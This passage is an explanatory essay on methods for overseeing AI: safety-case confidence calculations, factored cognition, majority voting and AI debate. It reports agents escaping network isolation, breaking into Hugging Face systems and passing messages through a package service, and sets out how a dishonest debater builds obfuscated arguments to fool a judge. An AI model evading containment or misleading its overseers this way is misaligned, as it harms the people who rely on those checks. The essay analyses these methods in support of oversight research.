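Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Their writers split the main claim into subclaims until each one can be checked against evidence. If the probabilities given to the subclaims are too low, a safety case errs towards caution and may block a system that is fine. The same error in Carlsmith's chain makes the world look safer than it is, because the chain's conclusion is a catastrophe.

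Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tested two ways of calculating confidence in the main claim. Both come from Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and checking safety cases. One multiplies the probabilities, and the other adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability.

Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower bound on the probability that every claim is true. The same calculation with the questions' false-alarm rates gave the lowest possible share of safe replies that pass a checklist. If twenty claims are each 99 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is at least 80 per cent, and 82 per cent if they are independent. The bound holds however the claims depend on one another, although Barrett and colleagues list independence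 among its assumptions.

The bound applies only to the claims on the list. If the list omits a danger, all twenty claims can be true and the system can still be dangerous. A developer can add a claim that the other twenty are sufficient, and giving it a probability of 90 per cent lowers the bound from 80 to 70 per cent. However, someone who has overlooked a danger doesn't know how much to subtract for it.

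Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that, if AI made a new type of attack possible, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This required three subclaims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five more days, and the system would go offline within another day. For illustration, they assigned the subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. They gave four supporting claims, about whether the evidence and reasoning were sound, probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9.

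The product of all seven probabilities is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the lower bound is zero. The true probability can't exceed the lowest of the seven, 0.6, so from these numbers alone we can only conclude that it lies between 0 and 0.6. The three subclaims probably aren't independent, because the same team and budget may be behind all of them.

Reaching 95 per cent confidence in this claim would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven components under either method. The methods agree closely here because dependence matters less when the doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about novel attacks, and these seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

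Both methods also penalise thoroughness. Every added claim lowers the result unless it is certain, so a developer who states a hidden assumption gets a lower number than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the figure by hand to compensate, which brings back the subjective judgment that the calculation was supposed to constrain.

Comparing the numbers may still help a developer decide what to investigate, even if nobody believes the final probabilities. In the example, one doubt was that earlier novel attacks had gone unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers might resist a shutdown because they wanted to keep the system online. Resolving the doubt about detection raised the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the one about shutdown raised it to 0.20.

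### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, are much more sceptical. In a study for NASA, they examined 12 proposals and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually offered an example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer, but rarely ran a controlled experiment or checked the method against past systems. The same criticism applies to the cyberattack calculation, since its probabilities are invented.

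John Rushby (2017) gives a reason to attempt these calculations anyway. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at a much less critical level. Regulators who accept less work for lower risks should have some idea how much confidence they lose. But according to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby would mainly use the calculations for less critical systems, which is a problem for anyone hoping to apply them to catastrophic risks from AI.

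Barrett and colleagues also propose having language models act as a panel of experts to supply the probabilities, so that outsiders can reproduce them. That would make it easier to check the numbers for consistency, but AI judges can be very consistent and still be wrong.

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases but does not treat them as a finished method. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before staff use it in their work and another before its public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI will stop training or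 withhold the release if the evidence falls short of the standard.

The document describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. OpenAI intends each layer to limit the damage if another fails. This changes the calculation, because a harmful action has to get past every layer. But extra layers help much less if they tend to fail together, as with two questions about the same dose.

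OpenAI's own incidents show why it can't simply assume that its safeguards fail independently. In July 2026, its models got round the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages through an internal service for software packages and reached the internet through the same service, so one weak component defeated two barriers.

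Aiming to reach an outside chatbot, an agent in training exploited a network fault on 20 September to send it questions, and this second incident went better. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers. Timings like these are better evidence for a claim such as "offline within a day" than an expert's guessed probability of 0.8, but they can't be used to estimate how many incidents monitoring misses.

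## Splitting a question repeatedly: factored cognition

The writers of a safety case choose every split and stop when evidence can settle each subclaim. In factored cognition, whoever receives a question decides how to split it, so the tree of questions can grow far too large for one person to write or read. The hope is that a model too weak to judge a hard case in one step could still get it right through many easy ones. But each new level adds answers that can be wrong.

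### How the tree grows

Each sub-question goes to a separate copy of the model, which receives only that question and the evidence sent with it, so the question has to make sense on its own. The copy either answers the question or splits it again. Whoever split a question combines the answers to its parts and passes the result up.

In the paracetamol example, the question "is this reply safe for this user?" might split into what dose limit applies to her, how much she has taken today, and how much more the reply recommends. The first sub-question might split into which illnesses she has mentioned and what the guidance is for each. The copy that looks up liver disease isn't told that its answer will be used to check a chatbot's reply.

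Running a large tree for every question takes a lot of work. Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate the tree's result instead. Ought describes recording how people work through small tasks so that a model can learn to do the same. In each round, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and developers train a new model to give those answers in one step. In the next round, the assistants are copies of the new model. Each already does the work of a one-level tree, so the person and assistants together do the work of a two-level tree. With three assistants per person, a model trained for ten rounds would approximate a tree with 59,049 leaves, the questions that nobody splits further. Imperfect imitation can add new errors in every round.

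Some current systems run such trees without the imitation step. In a prompt printed in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a planner lists the sub-questions and marks which ones depend on the answers to others. The model that answers a sub-question never sees the whole problem, so the planner must copy the original wording instead of paraphrasing it. In the version studied in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each model returns only its answer to the level above. Each model therefore has less to read, but the model above can't check how the one below reached its answer.

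### How errors grow with the tree

Suppose every question splits into three, each leaf answer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent.

| Levels of splitting | Leaves | Chance that at least one leaf is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 | 24% |
| 4 | 81 | 56% |
| 5 | 243 | 91% |
| 6 | 729 | 99.9% |

The table leaves out mistakes in splitting questions and combining answers. A four-level tree has 40 questions above its leaves. If the splitting or combining at each of those also goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of an error somewhere in the tree rises from 56 to 70 per cent.

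A wrong leaf doesn't always make the verdict wrong. If the 81 leaves are separate checks under the all-must-pass rule, one false alarm is enough to block a safe reply. But if a leaf's answer for how much paracetamol the user has taken is slightly too high, the total may still be under her limit. And if three leaves cover the same fact and the level above takes the majority answer, one mistake is outvoted. So these leaf errors can make the verdict wrong at most 56 per cent of the time.

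In arithmetic, a wrong step usually spoils the result. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 functions that each required two values of a simpler function. The model listed the values it needed, worked them out separately and then combined them. With functions nested one, two and three levels deep, it got 22, 5.7 and 0.9 per cent of the answers right, compared with 2.8, 0.6 and 0 per cent when it answered directly. Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell sharply with each added level. GPT-3 made far more mistakes per step than current models do, so a current model could go much deeper before its accuracy fell as far.

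### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a way to offset this growth, which he called reliability amplification. In its simplest form, three copies answer each question and the majority wins. If each copy is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or when all three do, which has probability e³. The total is

3e² − 2e³.

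An error rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent. In the tree with 81 leaves, the chance of at least one wrong leaf falls from 56 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, if the copies' errors are independent. This requires 243 leaf answers instead of 81.

Iterated amplification needs this correction in every round. Suppose an answer depends on three calls to the model and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. An error rate of 1 per cent per call then becomes 3 per cent for the answer. If the developer runs the whole combination three times and takes the majority answer, the rate drops to 0.26 per cent, so the next round starts with a more reliable model than the last. This works as long as the initial error rate is below about 4.4 per cent. With 100 calls per answer, the number of assistants in Ought's thought experiment, the initial rate would have to be below about 1 in 30,000. At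 1 per cent, the combined answer would be wrong 63 per cent of the time, and voting would raise that to 70 per cent.

Christiano's own procedure is more elaborate because many questions have several acceptable answers, so simply counting matching answers won't work. Three copies discuss the question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If one copy has gone wrong, the other two must be able to recognise each other's proposals as good. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If copies with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, the error rate can't be reduced below 1 per cent.

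He also points out that a faulty copy could win the discussion if it were much more capable than the others. A task with many steps is harder than giving a single answer, because adopting one copy's plan helps only if the other two understand it well enough to continue it when that copy fails.

### When more votes don't help

Voting increases errors on questions that the judge usually gets wrong. At an error rate of 60 per cent, a three-way vote is wrong 65 per cent of the time and a five-way vote 68 per cent. With enough votes, the wrong answer is almost certain to win.

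One such question can undo the benefit of voting for a whole tree. Suppose the judge is wrong 60 per cent of the time about whether "the same again" counts as recommending a dose, and 1 per cent of the time on each of the other 80 leaves. Without voting, the chance of at least one wrong leaf is 82 per cent. Three-way voting reduces it to 66 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the one hard question. Christiano's scheme assumes that failures are rare on every question. He treats inputs that reliably cause a model to fail as a separate problem, security amplification.

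Correlated errors also limit what voting can do. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of correlated voters, even an unlimited number of them leaves the majority with an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Here p is the chance that one voter is right, ρ is the correlation between the hidden influences on different voters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 99 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.5, the majority is wrong 0.05 per cent of the time. Across 81 leaves, the chance of at least one error is then 4 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for just three independent voters.

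So far, the votes have been counted correctly. Software can do this when the answers are "safe" and "unsafe". When they are written explanations, a model has to decide which of them agree or which is best, and it may get that wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the same problem in 1952 for computers built from unreliable parts. As Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, set it out, if the three inputs are each wrong with probability a and the voter reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

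(1 − ε)(3a² − 2a³) + ε(1 − 3a² + 2a³).

When ε is 1/6 or more, the result is less reliable than the inputs for every a between zero and one half, so voting only does harm. Below that limit, voting helps if the inputs are unreliable enough, but repeating it in layer after layer can't bring the error rate down to zero. It settles at a level slightly or far above the voter's own error rate:

| Voter's own error rate | Error rate after many layers of voting |
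|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 31% |

Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no other design with three-input parts can exceed the 1/6 limit if the calculation is shaped like a tree. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to parts with more inputs. The limit is 23 per cent for parts with five inputs and 27 per cent for parts with seven. The practical lesson for developers is to ask, where possible, for answers that software can compare, such as a number of milligrams.

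Some systems use overlapping checks as well as votes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a four-step proof with an error in the third step. Some agents check individual steps, while others check whether groups of steps fit together. A failed group check reveals which step is wrong only if the other steps in the group are already known to be right. Overlapping checks can make up for agents that time out or can't tell whether a step is right. But the theory assumes that an agent never gives a confident wrong answer, such as a false pass on a safety question.

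### A million steps without an error

The most striking success for splitting with votes is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed this solution without a mistake, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

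MAKER treated every move as a separate task. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came from confused reasoning.

If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

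p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k].

With p at 99.9 per cent and k at 3, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, so all million steps are right 99.9 per cent of the time. Without voting, about 1,000 steps would go wrong. If p were only 99 per cent, a lead of three votes would give a 34 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four would give 99 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why a million steps was feasible. When p is below one half, though, the wrong answer is more likely to win in this worst case, and requiring a bigger lead makes that even more likely.

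The errors were not perfectly independent even here. One step took 18 rounds of voting. Before Meyerson and colleagues discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if the errors were independent.

The same approach failed within 200 moves on a harder puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two rows of n pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Splitting the task into single moves failed beyond n = 11 with the model o4-mini. At n = 12, which takes 168 moves, the model got most steps right almost every time but was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Extra votes couldn't correct those steps. In Towers of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate was at most 8 per cent on every step.

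Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving up some of the isolation. When copies disagreed about a move, the system asked for the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, then voted on what those sequences implied. With this change, o4-mini reached n = 13. The method can't help when every copy gives the same wrong answer, because only disagreement triggers it. Different models had trouble with different steps, so a mixture of models might have caught some of those cases.

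Only some parts of a safety judgment resemble these puzzles. In the Towers of Hanoi, the current position contains all the information needed for the next step, each step has one right answer under the given strategy, and software can match identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the correct moves. Comparing the dose in a reply with a limit is much like this, but deciding whether the reply discourages the user from seeing a doctor is not, because two careful people may disagree and the evidence may be spread over the whole conversation.

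Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER the strategy for splitting the task, because they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They report promising early results from letting agents propose splits and vote on them, but those results are for multiplying large numbers, where software can still check the answer.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment with human judges that is closer to a safety judgment, because the steps required interpretation. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then supported it with subclaims and supported each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

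Each judge saw only one step. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were all true. Others saw a subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step. Under the all-must-pass rule, the method accepted a claim only if every step looked valid. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

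With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These arguments had about four steps each, and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent per step would be enough to reject that many true claims. Overall, 69 per cent of the verdicts were right, compared with 65 per cent when judges saw only the claim and quotations, and 55 per cent when they saw the claim alone. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

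Even this modest gain is uncertain, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results. For the two-level arguments, a step passed if nearly the lowest estimate from its judges was above 23 per cent. Accuracy was below 60 per cent with two other settings that Ought reports. The results also don't show whether the second level helped.

Ought examined nine false claims that the method accepted under one of the other settings, and in eight of them judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. One expert argued that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the review calling them "kids" and "brats". The whole review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the second expert could reply only with short quotations, and no single quotation was enough to show this. The same problem affected true claims when a reviewer expressed an opinion over two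 paragraphs and no short extract captured it.

### Answering in separate contexts

Keeping a judge from seeing the whole case can also protect it from being misled. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, comparing three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model related to Claude 1.3. In the first, chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering. In the second, it writes and answers sub-questions in one continuous text. In the third, it answers each sub-question in a separate context that omits the original question, then combines the answers.

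Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its answer. To measure this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. They also measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
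|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts made the model much harder to mislead, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. The separation helped because the copies answering the sub-questions never saw the wrong suggestion. When the sub-questions shared one context, the model was misled by the suggestion and did worse than with chain of thought. Separate contexts could also protect a safety judge from a reassuring phrase in a reply, such as "your doctor would agree", as long as whoever writes the sub-questions doesn't repeat it.

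In the column on inserted mistakes, Radhakrishnan and colleagues count a changed answer as a good sign, because it shows that the answer depends on the reasoning. But the column also gives a rough idea of how often an error in one step changes the final answer, and using separate contexts raised that rate from about one in ten to one in three. Separate contexts therefore make the reasoning more worth inspecting, but they also make it more important for the developer to get each step right.

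The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that a copy of itself couldn't answer without more context, then repeated them instead of fixing them. This probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Newer models may make this mistake less often, so the loss of accuracy could be different today.

### Whether good splits can be found

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that finding the split is the hard part. In his essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, interfaces are the boundaries where one part of a system meets another. He thinks good ones are hard to find and that people are bad at dividing a problem nobody has divided before. A designer who knows what a product should do and a programmer who knows how to build it usually produce something worse than one person who knows both would, even if each does their best to help.

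He also cites Ought's relay experiment, in which people took turns of a few minutes on a programming puzzle and passed on written notes. A participant told him that most of them spent their turn catching up or repeating earlier work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. Wentworth says this account basically matches Ought's official write-up. But the work passed from one person to the next instead of branching into a tree, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a carefully planned tree would do.

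Some newer evidence supports both halves of his argument. On the difficulty of splitting, *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) varied the size of the models in a search system and found that the model that splits the question limits the results. In one example, the question was who an earl's paternal grandmother was. A strong model split this into who his father was and who the father's mother was, and a small model looked up both answers correctly. When the small model also did the splitting, it started with who the earl's mother was, so its searches couldn't lead to the right person even though they worked properly.

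*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses records of AI agents doing research to estimate how much information is lost between levels. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57 per cent of the time. In records of systems with several agents, about one instruction in sixteen led to work that missed the point. Combining these rates, the paper estimates that two levels of agents keep 54 per cent of the findings that a single agent would keep, and four levels keep 15 per cent.

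Those figures are probably too pessimistic for a safety tree, because some search results don't deserve a mention and an assistant asked "did she mention an illness?" is unlikely to leave out the answer. The greater danger is that an assistant will leave out a fact nobody asked about. For example, the copy checking when she took her last tablets may notice that she has liver disease but report only the time. He also finds a benefit in splitting, since mistakes in an assistant's working are discarded along with the working unless they get into its answer.

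Wentworth has another worry, which calculations that assume independent errors don't cover. In a very large tree, some wrong answers will be persuasive, and people tend to pass persuasive answers up. The errors that reach the top could therefore be the most convincing of a huge number, even if everyone in the tree means well. Amplification is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find even when every step can be inspected.

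Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of an AI model, unlike employees, have no rival careers or departments to protect. They add that extra copies cost little to run, so the system can try several splits of the same question. Their strongest point is that every copy can follow the same protocol. A developer can spend months working out how to phrase sub-questions and report surprises, then give the result to a million copies at almost no extra cost, whereas a company has to train each employee.

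Wentworth accepts the point about protocols but says that anyone relying on it should make it central to the proposal and test it with people first. He finds the other points less convincing, saying that most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help and that bureaucracies seem to work worse as they grow.

His case is strongest against using factored cognition to solve AI alignment as a whole, because a single sub-problem that nobody can split would make the attempt fail. He agrees that some problems split well, and gives assembly lines as an example. A developer who checks thousands of replies about paracetamol can use the same split for all of them, and can test it on planted breaches before relying on it. When an AI agent proposes an action that nobody anticipated, a model has to devise a split on the spot and use it untested.

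## Debates in which an opponent chooses the sub-questions

Factored cognition relies on every copy of the model trying to help. Researchers designed debate to work even when one side is trying to mislead the judge.

### One path through a large argument

In a recursive debate, one AI model defends an answer and another challenges it:

1. The defender gives an answer and splits it into subclaims that together imply it.
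2. The challenger picks the subclaim it considers false.
3. The defender splits that subclaim, and the challenger picks again.
4. When a subclaim is small enough to check directly, the judge rules on it, and the ruling decides the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which an AI model has written a large change to a program. The challenger claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, so the defender traces the function step by step on that input. The challenger disputes one step, which calls a library (ready-made code). The defender cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version the live system runs and never reads the rest of the code.

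Debate can greatly reduce the number of rulings a judge has to make. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the splitting goes six levels deep, the full argument has a million leaves. The debaters state only 60 subclaims, and the judge rules on one. A judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time would make about 10,000 mistakes if asked about every leaf, but can make at most one in the debate.

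The challenger's mistakes compound instead. Suppose the conclusion is false because of a single false leaf, so that only one of the ten subclaims at each level is false. The challenger has to pick the false one six times in a row. If it picks correctly 95 per cent of the time, it reaches the false leaf in 74 per cent of debates. At 70 per cent it succeeds in 12 per cent of debates, and if it guesses at random, in one in a million. If it picks wrongly at any level, it attacks a true subclaim, the judge correctly rules that the subclaim is true, and the false conclusion is accepted. If that conclusion was "this action is safe", the verdict is a false pass even though the judge made no mistake.

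Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with limited time can use debate to reach the right answer on a very large class of problems, including some whose full arguments are far too long to read. But their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always work out which subclaim is false.

### Arguments whose flaws neither side can find

AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as judges and debaters. In *Debate update*, they describe debates about physics problems. They chose judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for the judges.

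Barnes and Christiano countered several tricks that dishonest debaters used. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so Barnes and Christiano required them to list their subclaims explicitly. Others combined true subclaims into a misleading argument, so each round added a question about which answer the subclaims supported, and the honest debater could dispute that instead of a subclaim. Debaters also made vague statements and later explained them in whatever way suited them. To counter this, the opponent was allowed to question a teammate of the debater who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement.

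Even with all these rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller factors and offers two subclaims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as not prime.

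The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors. It picks a number X and splits the claim into two subclaims, that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but it would have to factor RSA-2048 to pick a false one reliably. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges in the same way. By the time a range is small enough to check, it almost certainly contains no factor, so the false answer wins.

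The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof contains an error but claim not to know where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed, and the part the judge checks is nearly always correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could argue that an error in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find an error is better evidence that the proof is sound. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because they could construct dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones for all the physics questions they had been studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

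Their general recipe is to choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support your answer. You then argue that it is true and that it implies your answer, and defend both claims in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false conclusion and A be any statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims:

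- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one claim is therefore wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again using a new statement that is as likely to be true as false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. Each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, although the conclusion they support is certainly false.

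### Doubts too small to judge

A judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest argument trees, each with around 30 nodes even though less than half of the tree has been expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement at the leaves was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent.

A disagreement of four percentage points about one claim is small, but repeated across a whole argument it decides the result, as it did for long checklists and Carlsmith's chain of premises. The table gives the chance that every step is right if all are necessary and their errors are independent.

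| Chance that each step is right | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 29% | 8.6% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

A judge deciding whether to accept a 60-step argument would have to distinguish a step that is 96 per cent likely to be right from one that is 99.9 per cent likely, on a subject the judge doesn't know well. Barnes and Christiano report that a judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident in a leaf to favour the honest debater, which they think is probably unreasonable to expect.

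The judge needs so much confidence because of how Barnes and Christiano score the debaters. They use a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalises a debater who was nearly certain and wrong. They can't simply reward the debater who gives the higher probability to whatever turns out to be true, because if a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 per cent would beat one who says 98 per cent in 98 debates out of 100.

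Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and the opponent gives it 96 per cent. If the leaf is true, the honest debater's advantage is ln(0.999/0.96), or 0.04. If it is false, the opponent's advantage is ln(0.04/0.001), or 3.7. The honest debater comes out ahead on average only if the judge is more than 98.9 per cent sure that the leaf is true.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is reliable only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short enough for the search to find a single flaw or because it is so robust that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. Long experience may justify an expert's 90 per cent confidence in an answer even when the expert cannot write out reasons that a layperson can check step by step.

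Barnes and Christiano's experiments show that skilled people can build such arguments about some physics problems. The experiments don't show how often this is possible in other subjects, and Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in 2024 by giving up recursion. In their doubly-efficient debate, the defender writes out every step of its argument in a form a person could judge. The challenger points to one step, and the judge checks it. A challenger can find a flaw by going through the steps, since none of them has a harder problem hidden in it.

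*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains the method with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step might be to decide whether a particular study has clear flaws. The defender predicts what a human expert would say at each step, and the judge rules only on the prediction that the challenger disputes. The number of human rulings stays the same however long the review is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the review requires, even if its opponent uses far more.

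Doubly-efficient debate can be very long, because a model may have learned shortcuts that take many steps to spell out. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. Doubly-efficient debate requires all million smaller steps. A two-level recursive debate would need only 2,000, the original 1,000 and another 1,000 to explain the disputed one. But if the debaters can't tell which of the original steps are right, one step may be wrong and the challenger would again have to guess which one to dispute.

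### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. It gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true, which can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
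3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the steps repeat until the judge can rule directly.

The prover earns a reward in the last round if the judge's ruling shows that the probability was wrong in the direction the prover predicted. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't predict the direction and gains nothing on average.

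Suppose an answer rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent probability of being true. The prover picks one and says its probability is too low, and the judge rules on whether the subclaim is true. The prover gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so the average gain is zero. The average is also zero if the prover always says "too high".

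An estimator could cheat by assigning a low probability to a true claim and then accurate probabilities to its subclaims. To prevent this, each round also includes a check that the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with its probability for the claim they support. If they aren't, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the error. Rewards grow steeply from round to round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes an inconsistency earns more than it lost in earlier rounds.

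Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum reward, whatever the estimator does, if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable (a condition explained below). They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward close to zero on the questions it gets wrong, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. Training both sides to maximize their rewards should therefore lead the prover to tell the truth.

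The estimator could be much larger than "comparable" suggests, however, because the limit on its size includes the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a million. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs the estimator using the correct answers, so developers couldn't use the same procedure on questions whose answers are unknown. They would have to hope that training finds an estimator that is good enough.

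### Stable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause even smaller errors in the probability of its conclusion. Formally, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem uses a ρ of one half, so if each subclaim's probability changes by less than 5 percentage points, the conclusion's must change by less than 2.5 points.

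An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true fails this test. The conclusion is certain if every subclaim is, but if the estimator lowers the probability of each subclaim to 95 per cent, the probability of the conclusion falls to 60 per cent, as in the ten-question checklist.

Now suppose the question is whether the paracetamol user's liver is healthy, and the evidence is a recent blood test, her medical record and her own answer. If any two of these are enough and their errors are independent, lowering the probability that each is correct from 100 to 95 per cent lowers the probability of the conclusion only to 99.3 per cent, so the argument passes.

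Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a stable version of an argument exists whenever each basic claim in it has enough independent evidence. They use a majority vote, as in von Neumann's computers. But the debate doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If the medical record only repeats what the user told her doctor, it will be wrong whenever her own answer is. Someone has to establish independence another way, and a mistake there can produce a false pass, because the majority may support a false claim.

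### How much the new protocol solves

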